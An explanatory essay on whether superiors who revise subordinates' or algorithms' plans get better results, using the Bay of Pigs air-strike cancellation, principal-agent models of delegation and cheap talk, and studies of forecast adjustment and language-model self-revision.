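# Do superiors who revise their subordinates' plans get better results?

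## What counts as revising a plan, and how can its effect be measured?

People who run organisations delegate much of their planning. A staff officer drafts an operation, or software produces a sales forecast, and somebody with more authority reviews the draft and often changes it before it goes ahead. Economists, psychologists and military historians have asked whether such changes help. The question is awkward because the person making the change usually knows less about the plan than whoever wrote it.

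The landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, in April 1961, is an unusually well-documented example. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had trained roughly 1,000 Cuban exiles to bring down Fidel Castro. To disable Castro's air force, exile pilots in B-26 bombers were to attack the Cuban airfields two days before the landing and again at dawn on the day of the landing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a digest of the official documents, the first raid only partly succeeded. On 16 April, President John F. Kennedy cancelled the second raid on the advice of his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk. The bombers could attack the airfields only once the exiles had secured an airstrip. The landing still went ahead.

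In *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Central Intelligence Agency (Cabell)*, Cabell (1961) described the argument that followed. He wrote that Rusk thought further raids would make the American position at the United Nations untenable. Cabell and Richard Bissell, who ran the planning, answered that the supply ships would be at risk. They added that the bombers, flying without fighter cover, might suffer heavy losses, in which case Castro's ground forces could overrun the beachhead. Rusk agreed to strikes around the beach but not against the airfields. He offered to let them speak to the President, and they declined. The Cuba Study Group (1961), an inquiry that Kennedy appointed, found that Castro's remaining aircraft sank two freighters the next morning, one of them carrying ten days' reserve ammunition, and that the brigade surrendered on 19 April.

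### Principals, agents and partial verification

In economic terms, Kennedy was the principal, the person who delegates a task and keeps the right to change the result. The CIA's planners were the agent, the person or system that draws up the plan. An AI agent is a machine in that role. Each side had private information, meaning relevant knowledge that the other lacked. Rusk knew how the United Nations was reacting to the raids, while the planners knew the purpose of the dawn raid. The Cuba Study Group judged that nobody had made the air plan entirely clear to Kennedy or Rusk beforehand.

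Kennedy could still check parts of the plan. Anyone with the timetable could see whether the ships were due to leave the coast by dawn, but he had no such way to check whether a thousand men could hold a beach. Even the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, admitted in February that their knowledge of the brigade was second- and third-hand. Kennedy's position is an example of partial verification, where the principal can check some parts or properties of a plan but not whether the whole is right.

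Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, make a related distinction between hard information, which the other party can verify at no cost once told, and soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. They also separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal learns either everything about the options or nothing. If she learns nothing, she approves the agent's proposal for fear of picking something worse, so the agent has real authority. Kennedy was between these two cases when he overruled his subordinates, since he was informed about the politics but hazy about the air plan.

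### Revision and its neighbours

Here, a revision is a change the principal makes to a plan's content before anyone carries it out. The Cuban case also includes the main alternatives to revision.

| Form of control | What the principal does | Kennedy in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts the plan as it stands | 16 March: accepts the Bay of Pigs version |
| Veto | Rejects the plan, with no right to change it | Keeps the option of calling off the landing up to 24 hours beforehand |
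| Sending back | Asks questions or demands more work; the agent redrafts | 28 January: asks for a reassessment of the existing plans |
| Limits set beforehand | States what a plan may contain before the agent drafts it | 11 March: asks for a new plan in which American help is less obvious |
| Revision | Changes the content | 16 April: removes the dawn raid on the airfields |

Overriding a subordinate's or an algorithm's decision means replacing it with one's own. When the plan is a single number, such as a forecast, revising it is the same as overriding it.

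Real cases don't always fit the table neatly. On 15 March Kennedy told the CIA to finish the landing before dawn, and the planners had the revised plan ready the next day. Although he had dictated the change, they had at least some chance to adjust the rest of the plan to it. Nobody had that chance on 16 April. By Cabell's account, the bomber crews were already in their cockpits when the order to cancel arrived. Redrafting a plan also doesn't guarantee that people drop the old plan's assumptions. Earlier versions, which aimed at the port of Trinidad, assumed that a beaten force could escape to the Escambray mountains and fight on as guerrillas. Bissell told Kennedy on 29 March that if the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed, the whole force would have to be withdrawn. Yet the inquiry found, according to the State Department, that the guerrilla option had greatly influenced the decision to approve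 the plan.

Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, describe two legislative rules. Under the open rule, the chamber may enact whatever it likes after hearing from a committee, while under the closed rule it must take the committee's bill or keep the status quo. They note that company boards can usually turn down a proposal but not enact one of their own. When a superior sets limits beforehand, the agent chooses from a list of options that economists call a delegation set. Much of the literature studies intervals, such as any budget between two figures. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, by Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), it is the proposer who, fearing a veto, offers the veto player a range of options instead of a single one.

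### The direct effect and the incentive effect

The direct effect of a revision is the difference it makes to the plan being revised. The incentive effect is how subordinates' effort and candour change when they expect revision, which affects plans the principal has not yet seen.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows how a subordinate's reduced effort can cancel the benefit of a superior's revisions. Let *b* be what the agent gains if his favoured project goes ahead, and *E* the probability that the principal learns enough to choose for herself. The agent works until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*)*b*. If *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward for effort falls from 0.8*b* to 0.4*b*, and he investigates less.

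Because of this, two researchers can measure the effect of revision correctly and get opposite results, as an invented example shows. Agents whose plans are not revised write plans worth 100. Agents who expect revision put in less effort and submit plans worth 90, which the principal's changes raise to 95. A researcher who compares drafts with final versions finds a gain of 5, while one who compares departments with and without revision finds a loss of 5.

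The incentive effect can also be positive. Aghion and Tirole point out that closer checking makes people behave better where everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. Hu and Lei give an example, with a veto instead of a revision, in which the direct effect is negative and the incentive effect is positive. A policy maker can adopt a mild policy, an aggressive policy or neither. Each policy suits one of two equally likely situations, and only his adviser knows which situation holds. The right policy is worth 1 to him, the wrong one −3, and doing nothing 0. In either situation, she values the aggressive policy at 2, the mild one at 1 and inaction at 0. If he approves everything, she always proposes the aggressive policy and he averages −1. If he instead commits to approving every mild proposal but only half of the aggressive ones, chosen at random,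 she expects 1 from either proposal and has no reason to mislead him. He then averages 3/4 if she proposes the right policy each time. The direct effect is negative because every veto rejects a policy that was right, but the incentive effect is positive because the prospect of a veto removes her reason to mislead him. The scheme works only if he keeps his commitment to veto some proposals that he has good reason to believe are right.

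### The missing comparison

To measure a revision's direct effect, one has to know what the unrevised plan would have achieved, and usually nobody finds out. The men involved in the Cuban landing disagreed about it. When three of the CIA's planners heard that the dawn raid had been cancelled, they said this would probably mean failure. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's adviser, wrote to him that September that the invasion would have failed even if the raid had flown and succeeded. The editors' notes to Cabell's memorandum record both opinions. The Cuba Study Group called the cancellation probably the most serious of the restraints on the exile air force. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, testified that the Joint Chiefs had thought the plan marginal at the start and still thought so after all the modifications. If the Chiefs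 were right, we can learn very little from one failure about whether the changes hurt. It is also unclear whether the unrevised plan for comparison should be the Bay of Pigs landing with its dawn raid or the Trinidad landing that Kennedy had turned down in March.

In statistical terms, each case has a potential outcome for every possible decision, but we observe only the outcome of the decision that was made. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge at a bail hearing. If she demands cash bail, she never learns whether the arrestee would have stayed out of trouble had she released him without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

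Comparing revised plans with unrevised ones doesn't isolate the effect of revision, because superiors choose which plans to revise. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, studied four companies in which software forecast demand for each product and a committee then adjusted the figures. The committees altered 92 per cent of forecasts at a food manufacturer and 8 per cent in one of a retailer's product groups. Planners in this field single out key products and exceptional circumstances such as promotions, which are hard to forecast. An adjusted forecast for a promoted product may therefore be less accurate than an unadjusted forecast for an ordinary one, even though the adjustment improved it. If a superior revised only the plans she already liked, the comparison would instead make revision look more helpful than it was.

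### What each kind of evidence can show

The best evidence on the direct effect of revising real plans comes from blocking revisions at random. Chance then decides where the principal may intervene, so her choice of what to change is part of the measured effect and doesn't bias it. A firm could, for example, randomly block its salespeople's price changes. A related field experiment, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare-parts chain whose merchants could override the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm. Profit was 4.92 per cent higher on average with overrides than under automation alone. A trial isolates the direct effect if people learn of the block only after the draft is complete. If the firm announces it a year ahead, agents have time to work harder or slacken, and the result combines the direct effect with the effect of their changed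 effort.

Randomisation also helps when the human can't be removed from the decision. In a trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation at randomly chosen hearings. Nobody knows what share of arrestees would have offended if released, but apart from luck it is the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Because every hearing had a judge, the researchers could only calculate bounds on how well the algorithm would have done alone, but these were tight enough to suggest that it would have done worse.

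The next method is to compare logged versions of a forecast from before and after revision. Fildes and colleagues collected some 66,000 "triples", each made up of the software's forecast, the committee's final forecast and the actual figure. Both forecasts can be scored against the same actual figure because a forecast has little effect on what customers buy. Practitioners call the resulting gain or loss in accuracy "forecast value added". Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, applied this measure to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Plans can rarely be compared this way, because a plan affects the outcome. The dawn raid was never flown, so it has no result to score. Logs also cannot detect an incentive effect, because forecasting software of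 this kind produces the same number whoever is going to revise it, while a human subordinate who expects revision has already let that expectation influence the draft.

Laboratory games are less realistic but often give the clearest evidence about incentives. The experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows what the unrevised plan would have earned. The experimenter can also grant or remove the right to overrule and observe how hard subordinates work in each case. But participants usually lack real private information. Fildes and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments in a 2006 paper, noted that participants often adjusted forecasts without any extra information, seeing patterns in noise. The researchers expected company experts with reliable market intelligence to do better.

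Historical cases are the weakest way to measure the effect of revising a plan. They are good for showing how a change to one part of a plan affects the rest, as when the Cuba Study Group traced the brigade's lack of ammunition to lost ships, and their loss to aircraft that the bombers had failed to destroy. They can also hint at incentive effects. According to the National Security Archive (2026), the CIA's inspector general later complained that officials had misled the White House about the chances of success when they should have told Kennedy to halt the operation. Months of reassessments may have taught the planners to keep quiet, or they may simply have wanted the invasion to happen. The documents don't settle the question, and the witnesses had reputations to protect. Jacob Esterline, who supervised the planning, blamed "people who know not whereof they speak". The CIA history that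 quotes him, in the National Security Archive's collection, also raises the possibility that someone was skewing the record in Kennedy's favour.

### Better by what standard?

Studies of revision measure at least three things. Plan quality is judged in advance, as when the Joint Chiefs gave the Trinidad landing a "fair chance". Accuracy is the distance between a forecast and what happened, but Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, show that many common error measures are unsuited to judging adjustments. Final results are outcomes such as profit or a beachhead that holds. A good plan can fail through bad luck, and a more accurate forecast may not raise profit. Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan (2010), in *Judging the judges through accuracy-implication metrics*, cite research in which the efficiency of stock control did not follow directly from forecast accuracy,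 and the spare-parts experiment supported the same point for profit.

A superior may revise a plan for reasons other than accuracy. In an earlier survey that Fildes and colleagues cite, 92 per cent of forecasters at a multinational thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts. Kennedy cancelled the raid to protect his country's position at the United Nations, not to improve the landing, so it is fair to ask whether cancelling it protected that position. The inspector general thought secrecy had been lost long before then and called plausible denial "a pathetic illusion". Accountability is another motive. Courts leave bail to a judge partly for legal reasons, so that a person makes the final decision. Someone who values that may want the judge to keep the power to overrule even where it leaves the error rate unchanged, and a study that counts only errors will miss that benefit.

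## When can a less informed superior improve a plan?

Suppose that a superior cares only about the result, and that her subordinates are honest and work equally hard whether or not she changes their plans. This leaves out subordinates who draft with her revisions in mind, and isolates the direct effect of the revisions. Even a superior who knows less about a plan overall may know something the planner doesn't, so she may have reason to revise it.

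### Moving an estimate part of the way

The simplest case is a plan that is a single number, such as how many units to produce. The subordinate's figure and the superior's own estimate both contain errors, but each is right on average. Let *A* be the variance (here, the average square) of the subordinate's error, and *P* the variance of the superior's. Their covariance, *C*, is the average product of the two errors. It is positive if the two tend to miss in the same direction and zero if their errors are unrelated. The superior moves the plan a fraction *w* of the way towards her estimate, so *w* = 0 means approval and *w* = 1 means an override.

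The error of the final figure is (1 − *w*) times his error plus *w* times hers. Squaring this and taking the average gives the expected squared error:

(1 − *w*)²*A* + *w*²*P* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*

Setting the slope to zero gives the best shift, *w* = (*A* − *C*)/(*A* + *P* − 2*C*). The curve is a parabola, symmetrical about its lowest point, so the error stays below its original value *A* until the shift reaches twice the best one, and exceeds *A* beyond that. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit this method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. The teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* derive the same weight and state that the best mixture is never less accurate than the better of the two forecasts.

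The following invented figures illustrate a superior who is much less accurate than her subordinate, with *A* = 1 and *P* = 4.

| Shift towards her view (*w*) | Squared error if *C* = 0 | If *C* = 0.5 | If *C* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (approval) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 1 (override) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

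If a superior's own figure has, on average, four times the squared error of her subordinate's plan, and their errors are unrelated, she can cut the plan's average squared error by a fifth by moving it a fifth of the way toward her figure. Moving it two-fifths of the way gains nothing, moving it halfway makes the plan worse, and replacing it with her own figure quadruples the squared error.

At *C* = 1 every revision does harm. Her error is then his error plus some unrelated noise of her own, as if she had read the same sales report and misremembered it. In general, a shift towards her view can help only if *C* is smaller than *A*. A superior with a poor but separate source of information can therefore improve the plan, while a better-informed one who relies on her subordinate's sources may have nothing to add. Wang and colleagues similarly note that two forecasts ideally fall on opposite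 sides of the truth, so that their errors cancel out, but that this rarely happens because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods.

It is less of a problem if a superior and a subordinate find the same cases difficult than if they make the same mistakes. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) construct an example in which a person using an algorithm outperforms both the person alone and the algorithm alone, even though the person and the algorithm do worse on the same type of case.

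Human and machine errors can be highly correlated in practice. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On a benchmark of questions about future events, the correlation between human and machine errors was 0.96, and cautiously mixing the machine's forecasts into statistically adjusted human ones left the squared error unchanged to three decimal places. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and mixing cut the error by about 3 per cent.

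### Acting on information of unknown quality

The superior would need to know *A*, *P* and *C* to choose the best shift, and she usually knows none of them exactly. Byun and Wilder worked out when a second opinion of uncertain quality is guaranteed to help on average. If it has at least some minimum relation to the truth, and its errors are unrelated or opposite to those of the original judgment, giving it a small enough weight always helps on average. If the two share errors, the guarantee holds only when the second opinion is informative enough, and the original judgment noisy enough, to outweigh the shared errors. This supports small changes by a superior who doubts her own view, but only where she has reason to think that her mistakes differ from her subordinate's.

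In *Enriching demand forecasts with managerial information to improve inventory replenishment decisions*, Rekik, Glock and Syntetos (2017) studied a manager who receives a tip after software has proposed an order for a short selling season. The tip, such as a rumour about a competitor, may change expected demand. It is correct with probability *p*, but the manager can't tell whether it is. The most profitable order lies between the one that ignores the tip and the one that trusts it completely.

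In one of their examples, demand averages 100 units and the tip suggests that it will be 30 lower. Each unit short costs 10 and each unsold unit costs 5. A manager who ignores the tip orders 108 units, and one who trusts it orders 82. If these are the only two options, trusting the tip is better only when *p* is above 0.64. The threshold is higher than one half because trusting a false warning leaves the shop short of stock, which costs twice as much per unit as having too much.

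The manager doesn't need to know *p* exactly. In the researchers' simulations, a manager who estimated it from past demand and profits earned a higher expected profit than under either extreme in about 80 per cent of seasons when the typical size of demand and of the tip's effect stayed constant. When both varied randomly from season to season, the figure fell to about 30 per cent. The favourable result therefore depends on the manager repeatedly receiving much the same kind of tip.

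Some true information cannot improve a forecast, at least by a common measure of accuracy. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen (2014), in *The role of contextual information in demand forecasting*, consider a salesperson who knows that a customer will place one large order but not in which month. Suppose the order is for 90 tonnes and is equally likely to arrive in any of three months. If he leaves the monthly forecasts alone, they will be wrong by 90 tonnes in total. If he adds 30 tonnes to each month, he will be 60 too low in one month and 30 too high in each of the other two, for a total of 120. They show that this kind of adjustment reduces the expected error only if there are fewer than two possible months, which in practice means he must know the month.

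They also consider a customer who might start buying more. Raising the forecast helps only if the probability of the increase is above one half. With two such customers and a combined forecast, a probability of about 0.3 each is enough, because it is then more likely than not that at least one of them will buy more. A superior who oversees several customers or departments can therefore use information that is too uncertain to justify changing any single subordinate's forecast.

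These results depend on measuring error in absolute terms. Squared error penalises large misses more heavily, and by that measure spreading the 90 tonnes over three months reduces the error from 8,100 to 5,400. Whether the salesperson should adjust the forecast depends on whether one big surprise hurts the company more than three smaller ones. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen add that advance notice of an order may help with planning even where it can't improve the forecast's measured accuracy.

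### Correcting a known bias

The weighting formula assumes that neither party errs consistently in one direction. A subordinate's consistent error is much easier to correct, because the superior can learn about it from past results without understanding the current plan. Suppose his cost estimates are too low by 2 on average, and his errors have a variance of 1. The mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. If she adds 2 to every estimate, it drops to 1. She doesn't need to know the exact bias, because adding any amount between 0 and 4 reduces the error.

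Kerkkänen and Huiskonen, following Goodwin, call this "correcting", as opposed to "combining" two forecasts. A superior can also do both at once by using the method in *Combination of Forecasts*, which regresses past outcomes on both parties' forecasts plus a constant. The constant corrects for the bias.

The superior has to establish that the bias is real. If she estimates it from *n* past plans, her estimate has a variance of *A*/*n*, so the correction improves plans on average only if the squared bias is larger than *A*/*n*. With *A* = 1 and a bias of 0.5, she needs more than four past plans. For a one-off operation like the landing in Cuba, there may be no comparable plans to learn from.

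Some biases are also deliberate. Rekik and colleagues cite research suggesting that expert sales forecasters treated forecasting too low as about 40 per cent more costly than forecasting too high. If the superior also prefers to err on the high side, removing the bias would undo a sensible precaution.

### Repairing flawed plans and damaging sound ones

When a plan isn't a number, it is often more natural to ask whether it is sound or flawed. In an invented example, a reviewer notices 60 per cent of flawed plans and repairs 70 per cent of those, so she repairs 42 per cent of all flawed plans. She also wrongly changes 30 per cent of sound plans, and half of these changes do harm, so she damages 15 per cent of sound plans.

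If 20 of every 100 plans are flawed, she repairs 8.4 and damages 12, leaving 3.6 more flawed plans. If 50 are flawed, she repairs 21 and damages 7.5, leaving 13.5 fewer. She breaks even when the flawed share is *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is her repair rate and *d* is her damage rate. For her, that is 0.15/0.57, or about 26 per cent.

The same reviewer therefore becomes harmful as her subordinates improve. If better training cuts the share of flawed plans from 50 to 20 per cent, her revisions go from doing more good than harm to doing more harm than good, even though her own skill hasn't changed. She could lower the damage rate by intervening less. But the flaws that good planners leave behind are probably harder to spot, which would lower the repair rate too.

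Language models that revise their own answers provide data on this arithmetic, because researchers can mark every answer before and after revision. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports two cases in which a model corrected 35 per cent of its wrong answers. In the first, the model initially got only 17 per cent of arithmetic problems right. It spoiled 19 per cent of these correct answers, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points. In the second, a larger model answered yes-or-no questions about short texts and initially got 89 per cent right. It spoiled only 5 per cent of its correct answers, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had so many more correct answers to spoil. At those rates, it would have broken even if about 13 per cent of its initial answers had been wrong, but only about 11 per cent were.

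The same pattern appears within a single set of questions. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about materials science, five models revised their own answers, making 342 worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6 per cent on easy questions and 1.1 per cent on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to lose. In about 70 per cent of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model had wrongly identified a fault. The models received no new information before revising, so these results don't show how often a superior with new information would improve or worsen a plan.

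Further rounds of review don't solve the problem if each reviewer has the same rates. According to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), accuracy under repeated revision approaches a fixed level, *r*/(*r* + *d*) in the notation used here. With the imaginary reviewer's rates, the share of sound plans approaches about 74 per cent, whatever the starting share. If 20 per cent of plans are flawed at first, 23.6 per cent are flawed after one review and about 25 per cent after two. The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no better at spotting the first reviewer's mistakes than the planners' mistakes.

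Counting plans in this way assumes that repairing a flawed plan does as much good as damaging a sound one does harm. If a repair does four times as much good as damage does harm, the break-even share of flawed plans falls from 26 to about 8 per cent. If damage does four times as much harm as a repair does good, the share rises to about 59 per cent. A superior may therefore be right to check a safety plan, where fixing a flaw can prevent serious harm, but not a seating plan that is equally likely to be flawed.

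The reviewer's time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. A figure is worth reviewing only if its probability of being correct is below 1 − *r*ₕ − *c*/*L*, where *r*ₕ is the chance that an error remains after review, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error. Suppose a figure is 95 per cent likely to be correct, and review costs 3 and leaves a 2 per cent chance of error. If an error costs 50, the threshold is 92 per cent, so review isn't worthwhile. If an error costs 500, the threshold rises to 97.4 per cent and review is worthwhile.

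A weaker reviewer can have a low damage rate. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked people and language models to revise each other's answers. The people changed fewer answers than the models did, and a larger share of their changes were improvements. Their revisions did no net harm to drafts from almost every source, even where the drafts were better than their own first attempts. The models tended to revise a draft towards the answer they would have given anyway, which helped only if the draft was worse than that answer.

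A less informed superior is safest changing only the parts of a plan that are certainly wrong. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) analysed yes-or-no decisions by calibrated judges, meaning that events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. Any fixed rule for combining the judges' probabilities will in some situations be less accurate than the worst judge, unless it in effect always follows the same judge. The exception is that a second judge can safely overrule the first when she is completely certain. Being 95 per cent sure isn't enough, because she may be wrong more often in the cases where the other judge disagrees. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often combining judgments reduces accuracy. Peng and colleagues also note that the problem can be avoided if the judgments are independent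 or if there is a record of how the judges have performed together.

### When the parts of a plan depend on one another

When the parts of a plan depend on one another, even a change that is right in itself can spoil parts that nobody touched. A bad change to a single estimate, by contrast, makes only that estimate worse.

Suppose a bicycle maker's planner orders frames and pairs of wheels in equal numbers. The company loses the squared difference between frames and demand, plus *k* times the squared difference between frames and pairs of wheels. His superior has the same accuracy as in the table above, with *A* = 1, *P* = 4 and *C* = 0. She moves the frame order a fraction *w* of the way towards her own view but forgets to change the wheel order. The resulting gap between frames and pairs of wheels is *w* times the difference between their views, and that difference has a variance of *A*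 + *P* = 5. The expected loss is therefore (1 − *w*)² + 4*w*² + 5*kw*².

If mismatched parts do no harm, *k* = 0 and the best shift is 0.2, as before. With *k* = 1, the best shift is 0.1, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.9. A shift of 0.2 would leave the loss at 1. If she changed the wheels to match, the extra loss would disappear. But following a change through a whole plan takes knowledge of how the parts fit together, which the planner has and she may lack. Suppose a change affects five other parts, and she has a 90 per cent chance of remembering to adjust each one. The chance that she adjusts all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

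Kennedy likewise cancelled the dawn raid but left the supply ships' part of the plan unchanged. The weighting formula's advice to move part of the way makes sense for numerical estimates, but it doesn't always make sense for such plans. Kennedy, for example, couldn't have landed the brigade halfway between Trinidad and the Bay of Pigs.

A superior can also have an advantage when plans depend on each other. A planner knows how the parts of his plan fit together, but a superior who reviews several plans may be the only person who can see that two of them need the same ships. She can be certain that one of the plans has to change without knowing which change would do the least harm.

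## How does the prospect of revision change what subordinates propose?

The previous section's calculations left out the effect of expected revision on subordinates' incentives, which is the subject of much of the economic theory of delegation. A subordinate who expects revision may work less or tell his superior less of what he knows, and the loss from either can be larger than the gain from her revisions.

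### Work that may be wasted

In Aghion and Tirole's model, introduced earlier, a superior and her subordinate each learn either everything about the possible projects or nothing. The subordinate learns everything with probability *e* and the superior with probability *E*. If she learns everything, she carries out her own favourite project, whatever he has proposed. If only he does, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither does, they carry out no project, because some projects are so bad that neither person would choose blindly.

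If her best payoff is 1 and his favourite project brings her a fraction *a* of that on average, then her expected payoff is *E* + (1 − *E*)*ea*, before subtracting the cost of her own investigation.

The subordinate's reward for effort falls as *E* rises, as in the earlier example, even if he would be happy with the project his superior picks. In the model, he holds back because his work may turn out to be unnecessary, not because he resents being overruled.

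For example, suppose that his favourite project gives her 0.8 of her best payoff and that his effort is 1 − *E*. (Effort takes this form if his favourite project gives him a payoff of 1 and effort *e* reduces his payoff by *e*²/2.) Her payoff is then *E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)².

| Chance that she knows her best alternative (*E*) | His effort | Her payoff if his effort had stayed at 1 | Her actual payoff |
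|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

A superior who never intervenes gets a payoff of 0.8. Her payoff falls to about 0.69 when *E* is 0.375, and it rises above 0.8 again only when *E* is above 0.75. Intervening therefore leaves her better off only if she knows her best alternative more than three-quarters of the time, even before counting the time she spends finding it.

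At *E* = 0.5, the subordinate's proposals alone would bring his superior 0.4, down from 0.8 when she stayed out. Her interventions raise this to 0.7, which is still less than she would have had by leaving him alone. Only 0.05 of the 0.3 gain comes from replacing his proposals with better ones. The other 0.25 comes from cases where he had nothing to propose, which are common partly because he expected her to step in.

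These figures depend on the assumptions. If his effort fell only half as fast, her payoff would never drop below 0.775, and she would gain by intervening once *E* passed 0.5. A superior also has more to lose by intervening when her subordinate's projects are good. If his favourite brought her only 0.6 of her best payoff, she would break even at an *E* of one third, and if it brought her half or less, any added knowledge would help her.

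The superior who gets 0.8 in this example stays out entirely. One who only gives up the right to overrule him might still suggest her own favourite project when he finds nothing, so he has less reason to worry about finding nothing. Suppose that *E* is 0.5 and her favourite project is worth 0.8 to him. Without the right to overrule, she gets an effort of 0.6 from him and a payoff of 0.68, slightly less than the 0.70 she gets by keeping it. If her favourite is worth only 0.2 to him, his effort is 0.9 and her payoff is 0.77. Formal delegation works better here when he would dislike her choice.

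Aghion and Tirole call the fall in effort a crucial feature of their model. As noted earlier, effort rises instead when everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like. They also assume at first that the subordinate does not respond to money. If the superior can measure results and pays him enough for good ones, he chooses to recommend the project she prefers and works harder.

### Why good intentions are not enough

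The superior can't solve the problem by promising not to overrule her subordinate, because he won't believe her. He knows that by the time she finds a better project, he will already have put in his effort, so she will gain by overruling him.

Aghion and Tirole look for circumstances that make a superior's restraint believable. One is having too many subordinates to investigate all of their projects. In the model, she should take on more subordinates than she would if their effort were fixed, because her being overloaded encourages them to work. They remark that a promise to play golf instead wouldn't have the same effect, since nobody would believe it. Urgent decisions also help by leaving her little time to investigate. A superior who deals with many subordinates over the years can also earn a reputation for overruling them only when a project would do her real harm.

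Even a superior who has learned nothing about the projects can sometimes use her authority. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which one of the subordinate's possible projects would cause her a loss and he can prove which one it is. She refuses to approve anything until he has ruled that project out, and then approves whatever he proposes. This partial verification requires no revision, and he gives up little as long as he didn't want the harmful project.

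In the model, a subordinate who can be overruled also has a reason to withhold information from his superior. If he tells her something that makes her investigation easier, she is more likely to find her favourite project and less likely to need his. He gains by telling her only if her favourite is worth more to him than the chance of getting his own way, so a hard-working subordinate whose tastes differ from hers stays silent. A subordinate whom she can't overrule has no such reason in the basic model, because he uses her suggestions only when he has none of his own.

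Revision is hard to study when subordinates withhold proposals. Aghion and Tirole point out that how often superiors overrule subordinates is a misleading measure of who is in control, because a subordinate who knows his preferred project would be rejected may never propose it.

### Advice from someone who always wants more

A subordinate may also know exactly what a plan requires, without having to work to find out, and still not say so. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this problem in 1982. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) restate and build on it in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*.

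Suppose a division needs a budget between 0 and 1 million pounds, with every amount equally likely. The head of the division knows the amount, but his superior doesn't. She wants to grant exactly what the division needs, while he wants 0.1 million more. Each of them loses the square of the gap between the budget granted and the budget they want. He can tell her anything, and she can't check it.

If the superior granted whatever her subordinate asked for, he would ask for 0.1 too much. She knows this, so she would like to subtract 0.1 from his request, the correction for a known bias described in the previous section. But if he expects her to subtract 0.1, he asks for 0.2 too much. If she then subtracts 0.2, he asks for 0.3 too much, and so on, so she can't believe any exact figure he gives, however large her correction.

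The division head can still make a vague statement that his superior has reason to believe. Suppose he says only whether his division's need is low (below 0.3) or high. She then grants the midpoint of the range he reports, which is 0.15 for low and 0.65 for high. A division head who needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two budgets, so he doesn't mind which he gets. One who needs less prefers 0.15 and one who needs more prefers 0.65, so division heads on either side of 0.3 tell the truth.

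With a bias of 0.1, a stable arrangement of this kind can have at most two categories, because the number of categories *n* has to satisfy 2*n*(*n* − 1) × bias < 1. The left-hand side is 0.4 for two categories and 1.2 for three. With two categories, the superior's average loss is about 0.031, well below the 0.083 she would lose by always granting 0.5 without asking him. If she let him choose the budget, it would always be 0.1 too high, and her loss would be lower still, at 0.1², or 0.01.

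Dessein (2002) compared these two arrangements in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. According to Kolotilin and colleagues' summary, if the need is uniformly distributed, a superior does better by delegating whenever the subordinate's bias is small enough for his advice to contain any information, which in the budget example means a bias below 0.25. She does better by deciding without him only if his bias is above about 0.29.

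Delegation has its greatest relative advantage over communication when the superior and subordinate nearly agree. With a bias of 0.01, her loss is 0.0001 if she delegates and about 0.0033, or 33 times as much, under the best communication. When he reports to her, he can describe the need in seven categories, but the upper ones are still wide. The detail she loses matters more than the small excess he would add to every budget if she delegated.

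The loss occurs because the superior cannot promise not to revise. Each of her decisions is the best she can make given what the subordinate has told her, but he chooses his words knowing that she will use any exact figure against him. He suffers too, with an average loss of about 0.041 when she decides and zero when he does. Both would prefer it if she could commit to not revising.

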